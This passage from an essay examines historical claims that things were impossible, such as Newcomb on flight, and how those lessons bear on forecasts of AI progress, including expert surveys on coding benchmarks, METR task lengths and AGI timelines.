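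The rise is hard to reconcile with a general stall in 2026. It doesn't measure the pace of AI progress as a whole, because scores on a new test often rise quickly once developers start working on it. It also doesn't settle predictions with later deadlines, such as Dettmers's expectation that scaling can continue until the end of 2027 at the latest. In *AI Scaling Myths* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor saw virtually no chance that scaling alone would lead to AGI. Nobody can test that claim yet, because they gave no date and developers have never relied on scaling alone.

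None of the predictions of a general stall by autumn 2026 has come true. But these failed predictions don't establish that a stall is far off. For example, someone who predicted in 1995 that processor clock speeds would soon stop rising would have been wrong for nine years before they stopped.

### Which claims people remember

Clarke's examples also make pessimists seem wrong more often than they are, because people remember the failures. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted Newcomb's sentence about flight after Atwood had made the trip, but nobody had a similar reason to quote the claims Newcomb got right.

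Several limits that Simon Newcomb cited or predicted have held up. In a 1901 article, he noted that mathematicians had proved it impossible to square the circle with ruler and compass. He agreed with the scientists who called it absurd to try to make rain by setting off explosives over Texas, an experiment that Congress had paid for. He also predicted that airships would not become an ordinary way to carry passengers and freight. In *Side-lights on Astronomy*, he dismissed the idea of a balloon with the air pumped out, because no known substance could withstand the pressure. More than a century later, nobody has built one large enough to carry people. Even a plain hollow sphere of diamond, thin enough to float, would buckle at about a fifth of atmospheric pressure.

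This selection effect can be strong. Suppose experts declare 1,000 things impossible and are right about 900. If later writers remember half of the wrong claims but only one in a hundred of the right ones, they will have 50 wrong claims and 9 right ones to quote. The experts will seem to have been wrong 85 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 10 per cent. The same effect applies to memorable failed predictions by optimists, such as Simon's.

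### Forecasts recorded in advance

Surveys largely avoid this problem because they record everyone's forecasts before the outcome is known. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with unusually good forecasting records. In late 2025 it asked what share of a set of hard programming problems the best AI system would solve. Its report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, says the median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress, and it had found similar errors on three earlier benchmarks.

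A reader pointed out that this problem set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, a 95 per cent confidence interval for its underlying success rate runs from about 12 to 62 per cent. The forecast was clearly too low as an answer to the survey question, but how much the experts underestimated AI's ability is less clear.

A second survey supports the finding. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of the longest software tasks that AI would complete 80 per cent of the time, with length measured by how long the tasks take people. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours. The median forecast implied a doubling about every seven months, close to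 METR's average since 2019, so the experts seem to have given too little weight to the faster progress of recent years.

In the same survey, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. Allowing for the 20 per cent chance that it doesn't, the date by which AGI is as likely as not would be nearer 2057. The benchmark results are only a weak reason to suspect that this is too late. The survey defines AGI as outperforming very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and programming problems test only a small part of that.

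Forecasts of general AI have sometimes moved later. Benjamin Todd of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours reported that in December 2024 the median date for the first general AI system on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was 2031. By July 2026 the site's list of AGI questions gave October 2032, so the expected wait hardly shrank in 19 months of rapid progress. One reason may be that the question also requires a robot to assemble a model car, so fast progress in software isn't enough. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) found that only one of the individual forecasters it tracked moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

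### What separated good estimates from bad

The most important difference is whether a limit applied to the goal or only to one method of reaching it. Pickering's law applied to one shape of aeroplane, and Minsky and Papert's theorems applied to one kind of network. The limit on clock speed was real, but customers wanted computation, which chip makers could supply in another way. Airliner speeds stopped rising because the known ways around the limit cost more than passengers would pay. A forecaster who finds a limit on one method therefore still has to estimate what the alternatives would cost, and that cost may rise as research gets harder.

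A sound claim of impossibility also has to cover every design. The proof that the circle can't be squared covers all constructions with ruler and compass. Newcomb considered only a few designs for a flying machine and never calculated what the best one could lift.

Expertise alone was not enough to prevent mistakes. Rutherford knew more about the nucleus than almost anyone and was still wrong. Clarke's astronomers, though, were judging other people's fields, and Campbell could have found better numbers in a paper on rockets that Robert Goddard had published two decades earlier. Gelsinger had the advantage of forecasting a measured quantity with a known physical cause, only a few years ahead. He also made his warning conditional on chip makers continuing as before, and they changed course.

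These lessons apply to the shortage of human-written text for training AI. A forecaster may correctly estimate when the text will run out, but progress will stall only if no substitute works at a price developers will pay.
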